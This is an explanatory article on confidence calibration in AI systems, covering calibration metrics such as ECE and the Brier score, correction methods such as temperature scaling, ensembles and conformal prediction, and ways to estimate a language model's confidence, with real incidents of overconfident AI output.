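# Poor confidence calibration in AI systems

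## What calibration means, why its failure is dangerous, and how to measure it

Calibration is how closely an AI system's confidence matches how often it is right. Confidence is the probability that the system assigns to its own answer being right, whether read from the numbers inside a neural network or stated in a sentence such as "I am 80% sure". When a well-calibrated system gives a hundred answers at 80% confidence, about eighty of them are right. Poorly calibrated systems are usually overconfident, meaning that their average confidence is higher than their accuracy. Meteorologists worked on the problem first, since forecasts such as a 70% chance of rain can be checked this way. Machine-learning researchers later studied it in image classifiers and then in language models, the systems behind chatbots.

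A confident wrong answer from face-recognition software led to a man's arrest in Reno, Nevada. In September 2023, guards at the Peppermill casino detained Jason Killinger, a truck driver, because the software had matched him to a man the casino had banned for sleeping on the premises. Killinger showed a valid driver's licence in his own name. *Complaint* (Keyser-Cooper, 2025), the lawsuit that Killinger's lawyer filed against the arresting officer, says the guards told the officer that the software gave a 100 percent match. The officer told his supervisor that he doubted Killinger's story "because their software is pretty cool", guessed that a contact at the licensing office had supplied Killinger with false papers, and took him to jail. Fingerprints taken there confirmed Killinger's identity. This is the plaintiff's account, though much of it quotes the officer's body-camera recording, and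 the 100 percent figure comes from what the guards and the officer said about the software.

A face-recognition score measures how similar two digital templates of faces are, not the probability that they show the same person. The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a Florida wrongful-arrest case states that a 93% score does not mean a 93% probability, and that if the wanted person is missing from the database, every candidate on the list is wrong, whatever the scores. The officer in Reno treated a number as a probability although, as far as the complaint shows, nobody had checked whether such numbers matched how often the identifications were correct.

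Language models often give no numerical confidence with their claims. In October 2025, West Midlands Police, in England, sent a safety committee a report about an upcoming football match. The report cited an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United, giving an exact date and expressing no doubt, but that match never took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reports that one interviewee told the chief inspector of constabulary that the reference to the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The committee had already advised excluding the visiting fans eight days before the police sent the report, so the error did not cause that advice. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact.

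### The safety argument

An AI system that makes mistakes can still be safe to use if it signals when it is likely to be wrong, because a person or a fallback can then take over. A car whose obstacle detector is unsure can rely more on its other sensors for braking, and an uncertain diagnosis can go to a doctor. Overconfidence removes this signal by making errors look like correct answers, even if the error rate stays the same. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. If only one model's confidence drops on the remaining 10%, only its users know which answers to check.

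Three works in AI safety make this argument, each with a different emphasis. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early research agenda, ties it to distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system meets in use and those in its training data. The paper warns that a system may perform badly on unfamiliar inputs without becoming less confident. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings makes many mistakes on noisy ones, yet often remains highly confident. A medical classifier might be so sure of a wrong diagnosis that nobody flags the case for human inspection.

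*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) treats calibration as part of monitoring, one of the four areas into which it divides the field. The people who supervise a system need to know when to trust it and when to override it, and if they can't tell, they may defer to it. The paper also cites the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes, as a reason not to count on preventing every failure in advance.

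Rudner and Toner (2024) offer the version closest to a policymaker's concerns in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. They want systems that "know what they don't know", so that a system is useful where it performs well and harmless where it does not. They also want warnings to come neither too seldom nor too often, since a system that constantly expresses doubt about things it handles well is not much use either.

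The main difficulty for the argument, which their brief also raises, is that good calibration achieved in the laboratory may not hold on inputs that differ meaningfully from the training data. A self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco has probably never encountered snow, so its confidence may be unreliable in a Boston winter, when its passengers would most need a warning. The argument therefore supports relying on a system's confidence only as far as someone has tested its calibration under conditions like those of use.

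Other programs increasingly receive a model's confidence signal. Developers now chain language models together, with one planning, another retrieving documents and a third carrying out actions. Confidence can determine whether the chain acts, asks the user or stops. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that an overconfident mistake in one component passes directly into later steps.

### What the definition includes and leaves out

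In the formal definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use for classifiers, a system is perfectly calibrated if

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, the share of correct answers among those it gives with confidence p is p. No real system achieves this exactly. No finite test could confirm it either, because confidence varies continuously and few answers have exactly the same value, so every practical measure of calibration is an approximation.

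Calibration differs from accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right. A system that is right 30% of the time and always reports 30% confidence is perfectly calibrated but mostly wrong. Calibration also differs from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so adding ten points to every confidence leaves it unchanged but can ruin the calibration.

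A rule that sends doubtful answers to a person depends on discrimination, because confidence scores must separate likely errors from likely correct answers. Calibration then lets the operator estimate how many errors remain among the answers that are not sent. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider discrimination less useful in deployment than calibration, but this seems to undervalue it.

Low confidence can have two causes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data could reduce it. For example, a model may be unsure when a small town built its bridge because its training text hardly mentions the town. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the matter itself, such as the next toss of a fair coin, where no one can do better than 50%. More data of the same kind cannot reduce it. The usual calibration measures treat the two alike, even though looking something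 up helps with the bridge and not with the coin.

A neural network that chooses among several possible answers first computes a raw score for each, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the network's confidence is the largest of these, 0.67. A language model does the same calculation for each successive word or piece of a word. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example answers, human preferences or rewards for correct results, and often makes its calibration worse.

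The softmax calculation does not guarantee that answers given a probability of 0.67 will be right two times in three. Rudner and Toner point out that models are trained to produce accurate outputs rather than calibrated probabilities. They also note that the probabilities must add up to one over the available answers, so a network that reads handwritten digits must divide 100% among the ten digits even when the image shows a squashed bug.

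### Measuring calibration: a worked example

Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so the standard method is to group answers into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. If a system is perfectly calibrated, its points fall on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin contains, so a sharp dip may come from only a few answers.

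Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to a single number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The sum runs over the bins, n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. ECE is therefore the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, needs no bins:

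Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. A right answer with 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81.

Suppose a system answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 0.6, of which 24 are right. Accuracy in the 0.9 group is 45/60, or 0.75, so the gap is 0.15. Accuracy in the 0.6 group is 24/40, or 0.6, so there is no gap. ECE weights each gap by the group's share of the answers, which gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The Brier sum is 45 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 24 × 0.16 + 16 × 0.36 = 22.2, and dividing by the 100 answers gives a score of 0.222.

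Now suppose an operator accepts every answer with a confidence above 0.8 without checking it. If the operator trusts the stated confidence of 0.9, they will expect 6 errors among the 60 accepted answers, but there are actually 15.

There are two ways to bring the ECE down to zero. One is to lower the 0.9 confidence to 0.75 and leave the 0.6 alone. The other is to report 0.69, the overall accuracy, regardless of the question.

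| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 60 answers, 0.6 for 40 | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 for the 60, 0.6 for the 40 | 0 | 0.2085 | 0.58 |
| 0.69 for all 100 | 0 | 0.2139 | 0.50 |

Both repairs have an ECE of zero. But a constant confidence of 0.69 doesn't help the user decide which answers to check, so a system can have zero ECE and still give a useless signal. The Brier score does distinguish the two repairs because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Let q be the true chance that an answer is right and p the confidence that the system reports. The expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The reported confidence affects only the first term, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

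In the table, the constant 0.69 gets a better Brier score than the system's original report, even though the original carried some information and the constant carries none. A standard decomposition of the Brier score explains this. The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating likely from unlikely answers, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. For the original report, this is 0.0135 − 0.0054 + 0.2139. Reporting 0.69 every time removes both the penalty and the credit, which improves the score here because the penalty was larger. The accuracy term is much larger than either, so a difference in Brier score between two systems may reflect how many questions each got right more than it reflects their confidence. The AUROC and a reliability diagram are therefore useful as well.

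### Other weaknesses of ECE

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 0.81 confidence, of which 45 are right, and 50 at 0.89, of which 40 are right. In a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so ECE is zero. If the bin is split at 0.85, the model is underconfident by 0.09 in the lower half and overconfident by 0.09 in the upper half, so ECE is 0.09. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense remark that evaluators rarely justify the bins they choose.

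Small samples inflate ECE, because chance alone produces gaps and the formula counts every gap as positive. With ten answers in a bin at 0.8 confidence, even a perfectly calibrated system will show an average gap of about 0.10. With a thousand answers the figure falls to about 0.01. An ECE of 0.05 from a short test may therefore mean nothing, and a comparison between two systems needs the same questions, the same bins and plenty of both right and wrong answers. (The gap in the worked example is too large to be luck. A calibrated system would get about 54 of the 60 right, give or take two or three, and this one got 45.)

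Because ECE counts every gap as positive, it also does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A system that reports 0.9 when it is right 75% of the time gets the same ECE as one that reports 0.6 with the same accuracy. The difference matters for safety because underconfidence wastes a reviewer's time, while overconfidence lets errors through. Subtracting accuracy from average confidence shows which way the system errs overall. In the worked example, this gives 0.78 − 0.69, an overconfidence of 0.09. Where poor calibration in one confidence range could do serious harm, Guo and colleagues suggest maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 in this example.

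### Averages, groups and single answers

These measures all describe groups of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so no test can show whether 80% was the correct confidence for it. A patient who is told that a diagnosis is 80% certain learns that about four in five of the diagnoses the system gives this number are right, but not whether their own case resembles the others.

A system can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for particular groups. Suppose a diagnostic system reports 80% confidence for a thousand patients, half from hospital A and half from hospital B. It is right 95% of the time at A and 65% of the time at B. Across all thousand patients it is right 80% of the time, so it looks perfectly calibrated, but at hospital B it is overconfident by 15 points.

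Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires calibration to hold, within a small tolerance, in every group in a large collection. The evaluator chooses the groups, which may overlap (women, people over 70, patients at hospital B). For confidence, the condition is P(correct | confidence = p, member of group G) ≈ p, for every group G in the collection and every p. An algorithm can meet it by repeatedly finding a group and a confidence level where confidence differs from accuracy by more than the tolerance, and shifting the confidences there. Each shift lowers the squared error by at least some minimum amount, and squared error cannot fall below zero, so the process must end.

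Calibration within groups improves on a single average, but it does not guarantee calibration for each person. It protects only groups that someone can specify from the available data and that contain enough cases to measure, so it does not help patients with an unrecorded condition. Shrinking the groups does not solve this, because a group of one provides a single right or wrong answer rather than a frequency to compare with the system's confidence. Distribution shift can also undo calibration within groups, just as it can undo overall calibration.

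### How far developers report it

Measuring calibration requires a confidence and a correctness judgement for each test question, and most benchmarks with multiple-choice, short-answer, mathematics or coding tasks could supply both. In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense nonetheless found that developers rarely report calibration. They checked the public technical reports and model cards for recent releases in nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. For every family, these documents gave results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration score. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had discussed calibration, but later releases dropped the practice. The researchers present their check as illustrative and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

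They want every benchmark result to include a calibration score next to the main one, and they want reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw in method. One of their reasons is that scientists now use language models to grade other models' answers and to generate training data, and an overconfident grader or generator can distort the results without anyone noticing. Calibration is hard to measure for free-form writing. An essay or a long piece of advice has no single correct version, so it is unclear what counts as right and which probability to compare it with. For other tasks, someone who needs to know a model's calibration will usually have to measure it on several hundred questions of the kind the model will face in use.

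## Correcting a classifier's confidence and flagging unfamiliar inputs

A classifier's confidence is usually easy to correct on inputs that resemble its training data. The correction relies on labelled examples of the same kind, so it can fail when the inputs change. Researchers have developed other methods for that case, but they need more computation and are less reliable.

### Overconfidence on familiar inputs

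In 2017 Guo and colleagues compared image classifiers from different periods on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. LeNet, an older five-layer network, had an ECE of 4.85%, or 0.0485 on the scale of the worked example above. A 110-layer ResNet, then a modern design, was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.53%, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

Their explanation starts from the loss, the number that training is meant to lower. For each training image, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct category. A network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower its loss by raising its confidence. Increasing p from 0.9 to 0.99, for instance, cuts the loss on an image from 0.105 to 0.010. A large network can do this for almost every training image, and the high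 confidence carries over to new images, where the network makes many more mistakes. In one training run, the network's probabilities for test images got worse, as measured by the loss, over a period in which its error on those images fell from 29% to 27%.

Guo and colleagues also found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with a weaker penalty on large weights. They said they could not claim that these factors caused the poor calibration, and the trend did not continue in later designs. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues measured 180 models from 16 families and found that newer or more accurate models were not generally worse calibrated. The Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer were among the best calibrated. Neither uses convolutions, the small filters that a ResNet slides across an image. A 300-fold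 increase in pretraining data had no consistent effect on calibration, so Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues suspect that architecture matters more.

Some newer networks are underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested several networks on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 9.4% because its confidence was too low. An older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 3.8%. On four collections of medical images, however, both old and new convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers. A developer therefore can't tell from a network's age or design how well calibrated it will be on a new task, or whether its confidence will be too high or too low.

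### Temperature scaling

The most popular correction, temperature scaling, leaves the trained network as it is and changes only how its logits become probabilities. It has four steps:

1. Set aside labelled examples that the network did not train on, and record its logits for each.
2. Divide all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax.
3. Choose the T that gives the lowest average loss on these examples.
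4. Use the same T for every new input.

Suppose two classes have logits that differ by 4. The confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.98. Dividing the logits by T = 2 reduces the difference to 2 and the confidence to 0.88. The answer stays the same because the same class still has the larger logit. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it.

On the 110-layer ResNet, this single number cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% and took a fraction of a second to find. The method also works on underconfident networks. Hekler and colleagues used it to reduce ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%.

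Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, explain why the fitting step is easy. As a function of 1/T, the loss has a single minimum, which any sensible search will find. At that minimum, the average loss on the held-out examples equals the loss expected if the network's probabilities were correct. But there is no minimum if the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out set, which can happen by luck when the set is small. The loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fit pushes every confidence towards 100%. Requiring T to be at least 1 prevents this, but also rules out the correction that ConvNeXt needed.

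Temperature scaling does little to improve discrimination. With two classes, it doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same.

Other corrections can be applied after training. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities, histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin in held-out data, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Some methods change the training instead. Label smoothing sets targets slightly below 100%, focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels.

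More flexible corrections can make calibration worse. Matrix scaling recombines all the logits, which takes about 10,000 adjustable numbers for 100 classes. When Guo and colleagues fitted it on 5,000 held-out images, the ResNet's ECE was 25.49%, higher than with no correction.

### High confidence far from the training data

The examples used to fit T normally come from the same source as the training data, so the fit does not control the network's confidence on other kinds of input. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) demonstrated an extreme case in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. Their program started with random images, altered them at random, and kept any new image that the network scored higher for some category than every earlier image. Within 200 generations it had produced images that looked like static or abstract strokes, which a handwritten-digit network classified with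 a median confidence of 99.99%.

A network trained on ImageNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations its median confidence was only 21.59%, although images for 45 categories reached at least 99%. Images built from regular patterns produced higher confidence, with a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. The researchers then retrained the digit network to put fooling images in their own category, but a new search found images that fooled it too. Since these images came from a deliberate search, the experiment does not show how often such errors happen by accident.

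Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of network has this problem because of how it is built. A ReLU unit passes on a positive signal unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A network of these units divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

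As an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions. Within that region, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. The logit with the highest rate eventually exceeds the others by a gap that grows linearly with α, so the confidence tends to 1. If there are two classes and the gap equals α, confidence is 0.73 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10. A temperature of 2 halves the gap, but doubling α restores it, so confidence still tends to 1 at any fixed temperature.

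The proof requires that no two classes have exactly the same rates, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, and experiments are needed to find out how networks behave on unfamiliar ones.

### Detecting inputs that fit no category

Some inputs, such as a photograph of a house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles, don't belong to any of the available categories. Out-of-distribution detection tries to identify such inputs so that the system can reject them. The simplest score to use is the classifier's own confidence. The operator chooses a threshold that, say, 95% of familiar images pass, and rejects everything below it.

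Hein and colleagues tested this score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten categories. The network's average confidence was 95% on familiar test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers. A threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted 78.3% of the house numbers.

They then trained a network on random noise images alongside the photographs, penalising it for high confidence on the noise and its most misleading variations. Only 11.8% of the house numbers now passed the threshold, and the error on familiar images did not increase. But for photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training images, the share fell only from 71.5% to 71.1%. A detector that works well on one kind of unfamiliar input may therefore be almost useless on another, and testing it on obviously strange images gives little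 evidence of how it will handle subtler cases.

### Averaging several predictions

An unfamiliar input can also have a right answer, such as a blurred photograph of a dog. The classifier's confidence should fall as the blur makes mistakes more likely. Two popular methods address this problem by averaging several predictions.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes deep ensembles, in which developers train the same kind of network several times, five by default. Each network starts from different random weights and receives the training data in a different order. The ensemble averages the networks' predicted probabilities. On inputs far from the training data, the networks often make different predictions, and the average is then less confident than most of the individual predictions.

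In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed Monte Carlo dropout, which needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, and developers normally turn it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani left it on, ran the same input through the network many times with different units missing, and averaged the results.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared these methods with temperature scaling on images, text and advertising data. For the main image tests, they distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five levels of intensity. They fitted the temperature on undistorted images, as a developer would before release. The table gives the median ECE over all the distorted versions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions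 exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling still helped on these images, but much less under strong distortion. The ensemble performed best. Size alone did not explain its advantage, since doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement under medium or strong distortion.

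Neither temperature scaling nor the ensemble helped in the advertising test, where the task was to predict clicks and the researchers simulated change by replacing some input values with random ones. The median ECE was 9.7% with no correction, 11.3% with temperature scaling and 10.0% with the ensemble. In another test, on DNA sequences from known and unknown bacteria, fewer than 65% of the answers with at least 90% confidence were right, even with the best method. Ensembles are a reasonable default, but they don't make confidence trustworthy on unfamiliar data.

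Results from 2025 strengthen the case against relying on temperature scaling. Hekler and colleagues distorted ImageNet photographs in a similar way and found that the ECE of newer networks fell as the distortion got worse. These networks start out underconfident, and distortion partly cancels this error by lowering accuracy more than confidence. Temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence, so it can no longer offset the effect of distortion. For one network, EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 1.8 percentage points at the fourth level of distortion and by 3.4 points at the fifth, compared with no correction.

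The safety margin depends on the task. When Hekler and colleagues adapted the networks to photographs of skin lesions and then distorted the images, calibration error again rose with classification error for every design. They attribute the earlier robustness to pretraining on large amounts of similar data.

### What disagreement reveals, and what it costs

An ensemble also provides information that its average hides. Suppose four members judge whether an image shows a wolf or a dog. If all four give "wolf" a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5. If they give 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01, the average is also 0.5, but the members contradict each other. The usual measure of this is

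disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For two outcomes it runs from 0 bits, when one outcome is certain, to 1 bit, when both are equally likely. In both groups the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. In the first group each member's entropy is also 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. In the second, each member's entropy is about 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is about 0.92 bits.

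The standard interpretation is that the first group shows aleatoric uncertainty, as with a coin toss, and the second shows epistemic uncertainty. Networks trained on the same data agree except where the data leave the prediction undetermined, so high disagreement suggests that more data would help.

Two recent papers cast doubt on treating disagreement between models as a measure of missing knowledge. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) argues that a large model can behave like an ensemble. Several such models then produce similar averages, so they disagree less even if the parts inside each model still conflict. The paper demonstrates this with random forests, which average many decision trees. The forests disagreed less when each contained more trees. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a mathematical analysis in which disagreement depends on details of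 training, such as the scale of the random starting weights, rather than on missing knowledge. These results are compatible with the finding that averaging often improves calibration, but they mean that low disagreement is weak evidence that a model has enough data, especially if the model is large.

Temperature scaling adds almost no computation to running a network. Monte Carlo dropout stores only one network, but a prediction from k passes takes k times the computation. A deep ensemble of k networks requires k times as much training, storage and computation. Ovadia and colleagues found that most of an ensemble's benefit came from the first five members, and the gains from extra dropout passes also diminished after about five. The passes can run in parallel, so with enough hardware a prediction need not take longer.

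Researchers disagree about whether these methods are Bayesian, meaning that they average over possible networks, weighting each by its probability given the training data. Gal and Ghahramani derive dropout as an approximation to such an average, but *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) objects that the spread of dropout's predictions depends on an arbitrary setting, the share of units switched off. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), however, prove in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* that ensembles compute such an average exactly if the starting assumptions may be learned from the data.

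### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It works with any classifier, however badly calibrated. To get sets that contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, a developer proceeds as follows:

1. Collect labelled examples that the classifier did not train on, say 99 of them.
2. Give each example a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
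3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new input, include every label whose score would be at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A skin image with probabilities of 0.55 for a mole, 0.35 for melanoma and 0.10 for a wart would get the set {mole, melanoma}. An easy image would get a single label. A poor classifier still meets the guarantee, but its sets are often too large to be useful. A system can also ask a person when the set has several options, as some robots do.

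The general rule for n examples and a permitted error rate ε is to take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The guarantee is then

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − ε.

Its only assumption is exchangeability, which means that the held-out examples and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. If so, ignoring ties, the new example's score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

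This 90% is an average over inputs and over possible draws of the held-out examples, so coverage could be 99% for common conditions and 60% for a rare one. Average calibration has the same weakness.

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. Suppose the 99 examples come from one hospital and the new images from another with a different camera. If the correct label now scores above 0.7 in 40% of cases, the sets include it only 60% of the time, and the developer can't tell this from the output. To restore the guarantee, the developer has to collect labelled examples from the second hospital and compute a new cut-off.

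## Getting a usable confidence from a language model

A classifier outputs a probability for each category, but a language model outputs one for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Researchers mostly use four methods to turn token probabilities into the probability that a whole answer is right.

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer token | Access to token probabilities, and an answer one token long | Does not suit longer answers, which can have many wordings |
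| P(True): the model's probability that its answer is true | Access to token probabilities, and a second question | Models tend to favour their own answers |
| A number stated in words | Only the model's text | Often too high, and usually rounded |
| Agreement among repeated samples | Only the model's text, but several answers per question | A mistake that the model always repeats looks certain |

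### Token probabilities and P(True)

The answer token's probability works best as a measure of confidence for multiple-choice questions. The prompt labels the options with letters, and the probability of the token "B" is the model's confidence in option B. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic's base models this way and found that the largest, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of tests. But calibration got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which the models chose too rarely.

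In a free-form answer, the probability is spread over many wordings. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" might have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, so the model gives Paris 0.7 in total, but no single wording has a probability above 0.4. To avoid this problem, Kadavath and colleagues had the model propose an answer, then showed it the question and answer together and asked it to choose between "True" and "False". P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True".

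Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers overall. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers.

The same team trained models to predict, before answering a question, the probability that they would get it right. The team called this probability P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the fraction that were right as the target, so 20 right answers gave a target of two thirds. They then added an extra output to the network and trained the model to predict the target from the question alone.

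P(IK) was well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.86. On other tasks, the trivia-trained model's AUROC ranged from 0.61 for story completion to 0.93 for arithmetic, and its confidence was mostly too low. Training on examples of these other tasks as well raised the AUROC for story completion to 0.85. A developer using such a predictor therefore needs examples of the task it will be used for.

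### A number stated in words

A chatbot's statement of how sure it is is generated text like any other, and ordinary training does not tie it to how often the chatbot's answers are right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a probability with each answer. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

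The error depended on how hard the questions were. Models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

The LifeEval test varies difficulty without changing the task. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within a certain number of years of the truth. The real probability comes from US life tables. The models' stated probabilities averaged 34.2% for a margin of one year, when the real figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a margin of 20 years, when the real figure was 92.0%.

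Michael and colleagues compare this to the "hard-easy effect" in people, whose confidence also changes less with difficulty than their accuracy does. Subtracting nine points from every stated confidence would correct these models' average confidence but push their confidence on easy questions even further below their accuracy.

Those models date from 2024 and 2025. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested the newer GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano on judging texts for qualities such as politeness. Their stated confidence had an ECE of 0.33 and 0.27 in one set of results, and 0.62 and 0.45 in another. Platt scaling, fitted on 1,000 labelled examples, reduced all four figures to 0.03 or less, while temperature scaling left them between 0.13 and 0.35. However, the Brier scores in the first set were still about 0.23 after Platt scaling. Always reporting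 50% would score 0.25, so the corrected confidence may do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Forecasting real events is a good test of stated confidence because the model can't have seen the outcome in its training data. *Are language models good at making predictions* found GPT-4 overconfident at both ends of the scale. Events it rated 80% likely happened about 60 to 75% of the time, and events it rated 20% likely happened about 35 to 40% of the time. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to how well current models forecast.

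### Agreement among repeated samples

If a model gives a different answer each time, it is probably guessing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measurement:

1. Ask the same question several times, letting the model choose its words at random according to their probabilities.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, using a language model to compare them.
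3. Compute the entropy of the groups, the same measure of spread as for ensembles.

Suppose ten answers to a question about a capital city include seven that mean Paris, two that mean Rome and one that means Berlin. The entropy is

−(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332 ≈ 1.16 bits.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary after grouping them by meaning. Without the grouping, ten wordings of "Paris" would look like ten different answers. With it, ten answers that all mean Paris would have an entropy of zero, and ten with different meanings would have 3.32 bits. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that semantic entropy detected errors more reliably than token-level measures, both on short questions and in longer texts.

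Entropy can rank answers by how doubtful they are, but it is not a probability. The share of samples in the largest group, 70% here, can be used as a confidence and checked for calibration.

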